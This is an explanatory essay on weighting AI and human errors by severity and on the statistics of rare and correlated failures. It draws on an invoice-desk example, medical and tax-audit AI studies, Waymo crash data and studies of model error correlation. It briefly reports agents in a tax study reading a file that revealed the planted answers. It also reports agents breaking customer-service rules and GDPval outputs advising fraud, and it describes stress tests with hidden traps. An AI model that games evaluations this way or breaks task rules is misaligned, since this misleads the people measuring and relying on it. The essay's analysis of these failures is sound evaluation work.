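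The NOHARM percentages need similar care. NOHARM uses cases on which generalists had already sought specialist advice, and most patients in an ordinary clinic have simpler problems. Doing nothing would probably be much less dangerous for those patients, and the AI systems might make fewer severe errors. The automated grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Wu and colleagues describe their figures as indicators for this set of cases, not as rates of real clinical events.

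Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 US generalist physicians to compare AI with people. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored each plan on how much of its advice was appropriate and how many of the needed actions it covered. They gave mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24.

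Physicians scored higher when they could use AI than with only ordinary references, but still lower than many of the AI systems by themselves. Some never opened the AI tools, and those who did exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average. They often left out good advice from GPT-5.4. Their plans combined with all of its recommendations would have scored higher than either alone.

This is fairly strong evidence that AI systems can give more complete advice than a generalist working alone on difficult cases, even when severe errors count for more. It doesn't show how they compare with the specialists whom these doctors were consulting. Because the study reports the physicians' results as weighted scores, we can't compare the 2.9% to 24.6% range with an equivalent figure for them.

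### Pricing missed errors and false alarms

The trade-off between omission and commission is easier to see in money. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, created the accounts of fictitious Brazilian companies, planted defects in them and asked AI agents to find the defects. They priced each missed defect with the fines in Brazilian tax law, and each false alarm at R$250, the assumed cost of the time an accountant would waste on it:

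loss = expected fines for missed defects + R$250 × number of false alarms

Some fines apply in full to any missed defect. For defects that take judgement to spot, such as a personal expense charged to the company, the expected cost is the chance of an audit times 1.75 times the amount, which covers the amount itself and a 75% penalty. Nobody knows the true chance of an audit, so the researchers tried three values. They compared two agents with a rules engine, an ordinary program that runs fixed checks:

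| Assumed chance of an audit | Expected cost of missing a R$40,000 judgement defect | False alarms that would cost the same | Gemini agent's loss compared with the rules | DeepSeek agent's loss compared with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | R$3,500 | 14 | R$5,087 higher | R$5,417 higher |
| 15% | R$10,500 | 42 | R$2,682 higher | R$4,439 higher |
| 40% | R$28,000 | 112 | R$3,329 lower | R$1,993 higher |

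As an audit becomes more likely, the Gemini agent goes from clearly worse than the rules to slightly better, though its lead at 40% is small enough to be chance. Only the cost of a miss differs between rows. The rules caught 93% of the defects that a program can detect but none that took judgement, while the Gemini agent caught 58% of each kind. A higher chance of an audit makes the judgement defects more expensive to miss, which counts most against the rules.

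Theodoro and Theodoro acknowledge that these results are exploratory. The agents could open a file with information about the planted defects, and they had done so in most of the runs that the researchers checked. In a second round without this leak, the best agent beat the original rules but lost to an improved set with four extra checks. On clean documents, the improved rules cost R$108 per company, against R$5,699 for the agent. On badly scanned documents, the gap was smaller, at R$4,937 against R$5,986, and could be due to chance.

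A third round with 60 new companies was exploratory too, because an automatic check confirmed only 121 of the 123 planted defects. That round led the researchers to retract two earlier claims about the benefit of letting agents see the scanned pages directly. They don't regard any part of the study as confirmatory. They also work at a software company, Avenza Cloud, although the results don't reflect well on AI agents.

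The third round also shows how a result can depend on the price assigned to a false alarm. Adding an agent to the improved rules found 9 more real defects and raised 123 more false alarms. It lowered the average loss by R$679 per company, although the loss rose at 45 companies and fell at only 9. The few large savings outweighed the many small increases, but if each false alarm had been priced above about R$581, the agent would have increased the average loss.

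The study included no human accountants, so it can't show whether agents lose less money than people. But it does show that an employer comparing the two should ask how much a miss and a false alarm each cost before asking who makes fewer errors.

### When an average hides a disaster

An agent's errors may usually be harmless but occasionally ruinous. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared AI models' work with an expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI, which ran the study, then asked other experts to rate how bad the work was when its model GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all ratings were catastrophic, a category that covered errors such as giving a wrong diagnosis, insulting a customer or advising fraud.

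GPT-5's work beat the expert's 39% of the time, so it lost at most 61% of the time, and at most about 2% of its work was catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert's work on a task cost $361 on average and GPT-5's less than $1. They note that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If 2% of GPT-5's tasks went catastrophically wrong and people never made such mistakes, a company that used its work without review would lose the whole saving once these mistakes cost about $18,000 each on average, and some wrong diagnoses would cost far more.

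The experts didn't rate the severity of the human professionals' failures in the same way, so there is no human figure to compare with the 3%. The 3% is also out of date, because OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

Later research has looked at the harm agents do through their actions as well as the quality of their work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Some of the tests put the agent in a customer service job where it could issue refunds and change bookings. An AI judge looked for broken rules, such as a wrong charge or a failure to verify a customer's identity.

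The researchers measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the violation is. Each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They then multiply the two measures:

risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

The separate figures matter because very different agents can have the same risk. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks (0.01 × 1 = 0.01). A company might be willing to use the first agent but refuse to give the second access to its bank account.

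Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall reliability score, which averages how consistent, robust and predictable an agent is. They deliberately leave safety out of this score and treat it as a separate requirement that an agent must meet, however well it does otherwise. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks and is otherwise safe. Its safety score, which is 1 minus its risk, would be 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower that score by only 0.0025, and a small improvement in consistency would make up the difference.

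That seems right for an overall score, and the invoice desk can apply the same idea to expected loss. It can set a limit on severe errors that holds no matter how much it saves on minor ones. A fair limit can't be zero, because the clerks make severe errors too.

Newer models in the customer service tests broke rules much less often than older ones, and most of their violations were of low or medium severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind, which is a concern for anyone planning to automate payments. The tests had no human comparison group and used only 26 tasks, too few to show much about rare severe failures.

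### Choosing the weights

The same invoice errors can support opposite conclusions under different published weights:

| Weights for minor, moderate and severe errors | Clerks' total | Agent's total | Agent compared with clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (a simple count) | 1,300 | 1,680 | 29% more harm |
| 1, 2, 4 (the ratios used by Rabanser and colleagues) | 1,620 | 1,808 | 12% more harm |
| 1, 8, 24 (Wu and colleagues) | 3,560 | 2,584 | 27% less harm |
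| 1, 25, 2,500 (the company's costs) | 33,250 | 14,460 | 57% less harm |

Neither set of published weights was meant for invoices. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes barely altered the ranking of the AI systems. This makes the ranking stable, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The $50,000 cost assigned to a severe error hardly affects the verdict. The agent's loss would be 46% lower than the clerks' if severe errors cost nothing and about 60% lower if they cost $10 million each. The agent makes fewer moderate and severe errors than the clerks, so whatever those errors cost, its loss could be higher only if minor errors cost much more than $20.

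The cost of a minor error matters more, because the agent makes 560 more of them. The agent would lose its advantage if each minor error cost more than about $691. If the difference in severe errors were due entirely to chance, that threshold would fall to about $155.

The conclusion depends most on how the graders classify the errors. If 8 of the agent's 1,560 errors graded as minor were actually severe, its loss would rise to about $689,000, more than the clerks'. A grader could easily make 8 such mistakes, for instance by marking a changed bank account number as a typing error when it was the first step of a fraud. The company should have a second person check a large sample of the errors graded as minor, for both the agent and the clerks. It should also check that a severe error costs about the same whoever makes it. The agent would lose its advantage if its four severe errors averaged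 more than about $144,000 each while the clerks' stayed at $50,000, or if a single fault caused the same severe error on many invoices.

People harmed by the errors should help set the weights. The accounting study prices a missed tax defect by the fine and the chance of being caught, as a company might. A tax authority would count the unpaid tax whether or not anyone found it. Similarly, the desk's $20 for a minor error covers only its own staff time. If many of those errors are late payments, a small supplier may have to borrow to pay its workers, and a cost of $155 per error then seems plausible.

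The finance department can estimate the company's own costs from past losses, and a few suppliers can say what a late or wrong payment costs them. The agent's vendor and the project's manager shouldn't set the weights, because both want the agent to do better in the comparison. Whoever sets them should write them down before seeing the results. The company should also publish the number of errors in each group, so that a supplier or auditor who disagrees with the weights can redo the calculation.

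## How much evidence rare errors require

Most of the agent's advantage in expected loss comes from its 4 severe errors against the clerks' 10, so the company needs to know how easily luck could have produced that difference. The answer depends mostly on the number of severe errors, and the sample of 100,000 invoices contains only 14 between the two sides.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The simplest case is a pilot with no severe errors at all. Suppose every invoice has the same chance p of a severe error, independently of the others. The chance that all n invoices go right is then (1 − p)^n. A high error rate would make a clean record unlikely, so the company can rule out any rate at which the chance of a clean record is below 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out solves:

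(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, if no event occurs in n independent trials, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A pilot of 300 invoices without a severe error therefore shows only that the severe error rate is below about 1%. To show that the agent's rate is below the clerks' 10 per 100,000, the company needs 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 invoices without a severe error, or nearly four months of the desk's work.

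A good agent will often fail this test. If its true rate is 4 per 100,000, well under half the clerks' rate, it has only a 30% chance of processing 30,000 invoices without a severe error. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.7 per 100,000. A single severe error in the pilot is therefore weak evidence that the agent is worse than the clerks. Allowing one severe error raises the number of invoices needed for the same conclusion to about 47,000, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000.

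### The range around a count

Once errors have occurred, the company can calculate a confidence interval, the range of true rates that the observed count leaves plausible, here at the 95% level. The usual model for independent rare events is the Poisson distribution. The upper limit of the exact interval is the average at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the average at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance. A spreadsheet can find both for a count of x:

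lower limit = half the 2.5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2x degrees of freedom

upper limit = half the 97.5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2x + 2 degrees of freedom

| Errors observed | 95% interval for the true average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The upper limit for a count of zero is 3.7 rather than 3 because this interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. The agent's severe error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2 per 100,000, a ninefold range.

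### Driving to safety

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

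The choice of confidence level matters here. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles. But even the longer distance is a minimum, because it assumes a fleet that never has a fatal crash. They also calculated what a less than perfect fleet would need, and how long 100 cars would take if they drove day and night at an average of 25 mph:

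| What the fleet has to show about its death rate | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (50% power) | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The same, with 80% power | 11 billion | 518 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 5% lower (80% power) | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

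Power is the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists. A fleet that drove 5 billion miles and truly was 20% safer would have only an even chance of showing it. The formula behind the last two rows is:

miles = fleet's true rate × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (human rate − fleet's true rate))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, showing a 5% improvement takes about 19 times as many miles as showing a 20% improvement. Common events require far fewer miles than rare ones. Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, and showing a 20% improvement in them takes 161 million miles.

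Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because they depend on the human rate being known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was back up to 1.20 by 2024. They concluded that developers couldn't rely on test driving alone to establish that their cars were safe enough before releasing them.

### What Waymo's mileage can settle

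Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table, and the fleet now adds about 17 million miles a month. Most of those miles were driven with paying passengers, after the decision to release the cars, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock.

In August 2026, Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars and reported that the cars weren't considered at fault in any of them. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver ran into traffic that included an empty, stopped Waymo car. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot, and another car then struck the motorcyclist. The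 third collision was in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo car coming the other way, according to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

Only the first two fall within the 271.3 million miles, because that total ends in June and excludes Dallas. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over that distance. The exact interval for a count of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 93% below the national rate to more than double it. A fleet with the national death rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance 37% of the time. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths, whereas a comparison with Waymo should count vehicles involved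 in fatal crashes.

If we excluded both deaths because Waymo's cars didn't cause them, we would also have to exclude the equivalent crashes involving human drivers. If that halved the expected number to 1.6, a fleet no better than human drivers would still have a 20% chance of recording none.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths. With two deaths so far, its fleet would have to reach a total of about 525 million miles without a third to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At its present pace, it would get there around September 2027.

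The evidence on serious injuries is far stronger, although the count is nearly as small. Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. The exact interval for a count of 3 is 0.62 to 8.8. Dividing by 58 gives a ratio of 0.01 to 0.15, or 85% to 99% fewer such crashes. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, the chance of 3 or fewer would be less than one in a billion billion.

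The count of three serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only on the basis of the police report and lists the severity as "unknown" until it obtains one. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the upper end of the range would rise from 0.15 to 0.23, and Waymo's rate would still be far below that of human drivers. Deaths are harder to judge. Human drivers would have had only about three over this distance, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

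### Comparing two uncertain counts

Waymo can treat the human rate as practically known because it comes from police records covering billions of miles. The clerks' rate of severe errors is almost as uncertain as the agent's. The standard exact method for two such counts starts by adding them together. If the two true rates are equal, each error is equally likely to have come from any invoice, and the agent's expected share of the errors is simply its share of the work:

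expected share = agent exposure ÷ (agent exposure + human exposure)

Suppose the clerks' 10 severe errors at the desk are a real count from 100,000 invoices with the same mix as the agent's. Each side then did half the work, so if their error rates are equal, each of the 14 errors is as likely to be the agent's as the clerks', like a coin toss. The chance that the agent would make 4 or fewer of them is 1,471 in 16,384, or 9%. Doubling this to allow for an equally large difference in the clerks' favour gives a two-sided p-value of 0.18, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

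The agent made 4 of the 14 errors, and the same method gives an exact 95% interval of 8.4% to 58.1% for its share. Dividing the agent's share and each limit by the clerks' corresponding share gives a ratio of error rates of 0.4, with an interval of about 0.09 to 1.4. The agent could plausibly make anywhere from 91% fewer severe errors than the clerks to nearly 40% more.

Even this range is too narrow, because the company estimated the clerks' figure of 10 from an audit of 10,000 invoices and then adjusted it to the agent's task mix. A vendor could make the result look better by treating the clerks' true rate as exactly 10 per 100,000. An equally good agent would then have a 3% chance of making 4 errors or fewer, and the vendor could call the agent significantly safer on the same data.

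Collecting more human data would help less than the company might hope. Waymo explains why with a school exam that 30% of pupils fail. In a class of 20, 10 fail. Comparing the class with 1,000 other pupils or with 100,000 gives almost the same interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the class. For two error counts, the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio is approximately:

√(1 ÷ agent errors + 1 ÷ human errors)

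The smaller error count contributes more to the sum. If the company had ten times as many of the clerks' invoices, with the same error rate, it would be comparing the agent's 4 errors with the clerks' 100, and the p-value would fall from 0.18 to 0.07. If it instead had ten times as many of the agent's invoices, it would be comparing 40 errors with 10, and the p-value would fall to 0.03. More of the agent's invoices would therefore help more, but they are harder to get because they have yet to be processed, while the clerks' old invoices are already in the archive.

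A p-value of 0.18 isn't evidence that the agent and the clerks are equally good. Even if the true rates are exactly 4 and 10 per 100,000, a trial of this size would reach significance only about a third of the time. For roughly 80% power, the number of invoices on each side has to be about:

3.92 ÷ (√human rate − √agent rate)²

With severe error rates of 0.0001 for the clerks and 0.00004 for the agent, the comparison needs about 290,000 invoices per group, in which the clerks would make around 29 severe errors and the agent 12. The desk would need almost six years to process that many, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model long before then. If the agent's true rate were 1 per 100,000, about 100,000 invoices per group would be enough.

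### Why the real uncertainty is larger

All these formulas assume that errors are independent, which they rarely are. Developers often run an agent many times on each of a small set of tasks, because good test tasks are expensive to write. Suppose the company builds 300 test invoices, runs the agent 100 times on each and sees no severe error in 30,000 runs. If the agent's errors depend entirely on the invoice, the repeat runs add no evidence, so the company has 300 independent trials and can claim only that the rate is below 1%, which is a hundred times the clerks' rate.

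Agents do vary from run to run, so the truth usually lies somewhere between 300 trials and 30,000. A standard correction is:

effective trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even a ρ of 0.1 makes the 30,000 runs equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones and raises the upper limit from 10 to 109 severe errors per 100,000. With no errors in the data, the company can't estimate ρ, so it is safest to count each invoice only once.

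Real invoices also come in clusters. If a fraudster sends four false bills in one supplier's name and the agent pays them all, the log contains four severe errors but only one deception. The company can count the episode as one incident, or it can repeatedly resample its data by whole suppliers or days instead of single invoices and see how much the error rate varies. Copies of one agent also share the same faults, so their errors are more likely to cluster than those of ten different clerks.

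Clustering leaves a trace called overdispersion, which means that the counts vary more from month to month than the Poisson distribution predicts. Pan and colleagues show how much this can matter in their reanalysis of California's disengagement reports. For each company, they fitted a trend to the monthly number of disengagements per mile over two years. They then measured the dispersion, which is about 1 if the Poisson model fits, and multiplied the standard error of the trend by its square root:

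| Company | Monthly change in disengagements per mile | Dispersion | Trend coefficient and corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 2.03 | −0.021 ± 0.016 |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.09 | −0.072 ± 0.012 |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 2.99 | −0.146 ± 0.042 |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 1.12 | +0.008 ± 0.023 |

Before the correction, Waymo's trend was almost twice its standard error of 0.011, just short of the usual threshold for significance. After the correction, the trend was only 1.3 times its standard error, and chance could easily explain it. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. Pony AI's counts were even more erratic, but its improvement was steep enough to remain significant after the correction.

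Waymo's cars may still have improved. A fall of 2.1% a month adds up to nearly 40% over the two years, which would be a large gain, but the data are not enough to establish whether it was real. The correction widens the range but doesn't explain why some months were worse. Pan and colleagues suggest changes in the fleet or the routes as possible reasons. If the invoice desk's severe errors had a dispersion of 2, the interval for its ratio of 0.4 would widen to about 0.08–2.1.

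A different problem is that repeated testing makes false positives more likely. Suppose the agent and the clerks are equally good, and the manager tests for a difference every month and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With ten evenly spaced tests, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%, because each test is another chance for random variation to produce a low p-value. The manager can prevent this by fixing the number of invoices in advance and testing only once, or by using a stricter threshold for each test. For ten tests, a threshold of about 0.01 keeps the overall risk near 5%. The same problem arises if a manager plans a trial of 30,000 invoices and extends it to 47,000 after the first severe error.

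Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes in data to December 2025, 94% in data to March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and 95% in data to June. Each dataset includes the previous one, so the three results aren't independent. But checking the results repeatedly as mileage grows can't explain a reduction this large, and Waymo has little freedom to stop when the results look good because it publishes on a schedule tied to federal crash reporting.

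### Learning faster

Few companies can wait six years for an answer. Several methods need less data, but each adds an assumption that may be wrong.

The most familiar way to get more evidence is to count near misses, such as payments to a fraudster's account that the bank blocked in time. Suppose the agent had 200 of these and the clerks had 500. The ratio is again 0.4, but the interval shrinks from 0.09–1.4 to 0.34–0.47. The company now has to assume that the agent's near misses turn into losses as often as the clerks' do. That would be false if the clerks' near misses were mostly obvious frauds that any bank would stop, while the agent's were plausible ones.

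Driving data partly test this assumption. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The same reduction in serious ones would have left about 10, but there were 3. Injury crashes therefore predicted the direction correctly but understated the difference. Less closely related events can be much worse guides. Pan and colleagues warn that disengagements depend on a human's decision to take over, so counting them misses dangerous behaviour when nobody does. They advise against pooling disengagements with collisions.

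The company can also test the agent on deliberately difficult cases. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up a test: run more tasks, corrupt the inputs, or disrupt the surroundings, for example by making a tool fail. For agents, they suggest planting hidden traps in documents, corrupting the agent's memory and offering it tools it isn't authorised to use.

An agent will obviously make more errors on hard cases than in ordinary work. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each test result:

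weight = share of such cases in real work ÷ share of such cases in the test

Suppose 1% of real invoices involve a change to a supplier's bank details, and the company builds a test of 10,000 invoices in which 5,000 involve such a change. Each of those 5,000 gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. If the agent pays the wrong account on 15 of them, the estimated rate of such errors in real work is 15 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000, or 3 per 100,000, with an interval of about 1.7 to 4.9. The company would need about 500,000 invoices from its normal work to see 15 such errors.

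The estimate assumes that changes of bank details make up 1% of the work. If they make up 2%, the agent makes twice as many of these errors as estimated. The test also provides very little information about the other 99% of invoices. With no severe errors in the 5,000 ordinary invoices tested, the rule of three still allows ordinary invoices to contribute up to 59 severe errors per 100,000 invoices overall. Hard tests are therefore an efficient way to measure known dangers, but they are poor at finding new ones.

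Simulation has the same limitation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes, and gathering it required no further deaths. But simulating human drivers' past crashes can't show what new kinds of crash a machine might cause.

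In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose forecasting an AI model's rare errors by extrapolating from many samples. A request that leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look safe if a tester tries it once. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a test set, measure how the highest probabilities grow as the set gets larger, and extend the trend to the number of requests expected after release. Their forecasts held up for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

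The method assumes that the trend continues and that the test requests resemble real ones. The second assumption fails if a fraudster studies the agent and designs an invoice to deceive it. The method also doesn't provide an error rate for humans, since a clerk can't process the same invoice 1,000 times and forget it after each attempt.

Finally, the company can use evidence from before the pilot. A Bayesian analysis represents earlier knowledge as a prior distribution and updates it with the new data. For rare errors, the prior can be as simple as an extra batch of invoices. Suppose the vendor shows that its agent made 8 severe errors in 400,000 invoices for other customers. The company doubts that those customers resemble it, so it gives their data a quarter of the weight, counting them as 2 errors in 100,000 invoices. Adding the pilot gives 6 errors in 200,000, or 3 per 100,000, with a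 95% range of 1.1 to 5.8, compared with 1.1 to 10.2 from the pilot alone.

Actuaries call such a weight "credibility", and they face the same choice when an insured fleet moves into new conditions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this problem. The weight of one quarter in the example is a judgement, and the vendor may have picked its most successful customers. The company should therefore also publish the result with a weight of zero, to show whether the agent looks acceptable only when the vendor's data are included.

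### Where testing stops working

Some failures are so harmful that their tolerable rate is far too low for any of these methods to measure. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000.

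They also made the point in a Bayesian form that is easier to apply. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it. Under a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is:

t ÷ (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. A clean record therefore gives only an even chance that the system will run that long again without failing, which is a poor basis for trusting it ten times as long. Littlewood and Strigini examined the other available arguments, including trends in past failures, backup systems and good engineering practice, and concluded that combining them all would help, but not enough to reach such targets.

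With human drivers, the death rate on the roads is 1.20 per 100 million miles, or about 3 per 10 million hours at an average of 25 mph. That is some 300 times the aviation target, so it doesn't count as ultra-high reliability in this sense. A large fleet that is already on the road can collect enough evidence about a rate like that within a few years.

Later work by Strigini and others shows that good evidence from outside the tests can partly overcome the limit. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) considered a system that might have no relevant fault. If there is an even chance, before testing, that the system can never fail, then after a clean test the chance of an equally long period without failure is at least 83%, however often a fault would make it fail. The chance is lowest when a fault would cause failures at an intermediate rate,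 because a fault that caused frequent failures would probably have shown up in the test, and one that causes very rare failures is unlikely to cause one in the next period either.

Strigini returned to the subject in 2020, working with Xingyu Zhao and others to study how to judge self-driving cars from road tests. They found that prior knowledge can substantially reduce the testing required if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety, but that testing still cannot feasibly demonstrate some safety targets. They also rejected extrapolating from a falling number of disengagements to a claim about safety.

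Testing can't rule out, for example, that an agent handling invoices will empty the company's bank account. If the company would tolerate this once in 100 years, or once in 10 million invoices, testing would have to cover 30 million invoices without such a loss, which is 300 years of work. Nobody has good grounds to believe there is a 50% chance that a large AI model could never do this. But a bank can set a fixed daily payment limit that the agent can't change, and engineers can inspect such a simple rule and have strong reasons to believe it works.

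## Tail risk from failures that strike many tasks at once

The ten clerks at the invoice desk rarely make the same mistake on the same morning. One might swap two digits while another picks last year's tax code. The agent may also run as ten copies, but they all have the same model, instructions and tools, so if one misreads a new kind of invoice, the others probably will too. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning one cause that makes many copies of a system fail together. It creates tail risk, the risk from rare events whose losses are far larger than usual. An error rate measured over a year without such a failure does not reflect this risk.

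### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose 1,000 workers and 1,000 copies of an agent each do one task, and both groups have an error rate of 1%. Each group will make 10 errors on average. How far a single batch of 1,000 tasks strays from 10 errors depends on the correlation between errors, r. This is 0 if errors on different tasks are unrelated and 1 if either all the tasks fail or none do.

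The variance of a total is the sum of each task's own variance and the covariance of every pair of tasks. With an error rate of p, each of the n tasks has a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds r times as much. Therefore:

variance of total errors = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. For the 1,000 tasks, it is 3.1 errors if r is 0 and 22.5 if r is 0.05. The term in square brackets is the same correction that reduced 30,000 repeated test runs to the equivalent of about 2,750 independent ones.

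A correlation too small to notice in a pilot can greatly increase the spread of the error count at scale, because the formula multiplies r by n − 1. The agent's error count of 1,680 in 100,000 invoices has a standard deviation of about 41 if errors are independent and about 408 if r is 0.001.

The standard deviation doesn't show how many errors a bad batch contains. An r of 0.05 could come from an agent that makes about 8 errors per batch in 99 batches out of 100, and about 231 in the other one, where it meets something that every copy handles badly. Its average is still 10 errors per batch. A manager who tests one batch has a 99% chance of seeing about 8 errors and concluding that the agent is better than the workers.

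Correlation between errors doesn't change their expected number, or the expected loss if every error costs the same. But a short pilot can easily miss the bad batch, and its measured average will then be too low. Also, 231 errors in a day may cost more than 231 times as much as one. A company can chase one misdirected payment by phone, but several hundred could leave it unable to pay its staff.

### Do AI models fail together?

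When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. Pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

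The chance figures are probably too low a baseline, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the others, and people who get the question wrong would tend to pick it too. For a human comparison, Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do. This suggests that models may also share more errors than people do, but the evidence is indirect because creative tasks have no wrong answers.

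Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. If the rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was an error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on a different result from the next employer's model.

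Copies of a single model overlap even more. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and fixed rules decided whether each had succeeded. The first agent always used the small model Mistral Small 24B. The researchers varied the second agent's model, with 6,000 missions for each arrangement:

| Second agent's model | Both agents failed | Expected if failures were unrelated | Second agent failed when the first did |
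|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92% |
| Another model from the same vendor | 38.2% | 19.9% | 97% |
| A model from another vendor | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87% |

The other model from the same vendor looks worst because it was weaker and failed on half of all missions. After adjusting for differences in failure rates, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that switching to a different model reduced the association between failures, but switching vendors as well made no consistent difference.

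Some of the overlap comes from the handoff, since the second agent started from the first one's faulty work. The researchers therefore also tried two arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's output, and copies of one model still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These small models failed on nearly 40% of the missions, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to an agent that gets fewer than 2% of invoices wrong. But they are good evidence against multiplying two agents' error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

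A larger pool of models doesn't remove the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3%, or about 8 problems.

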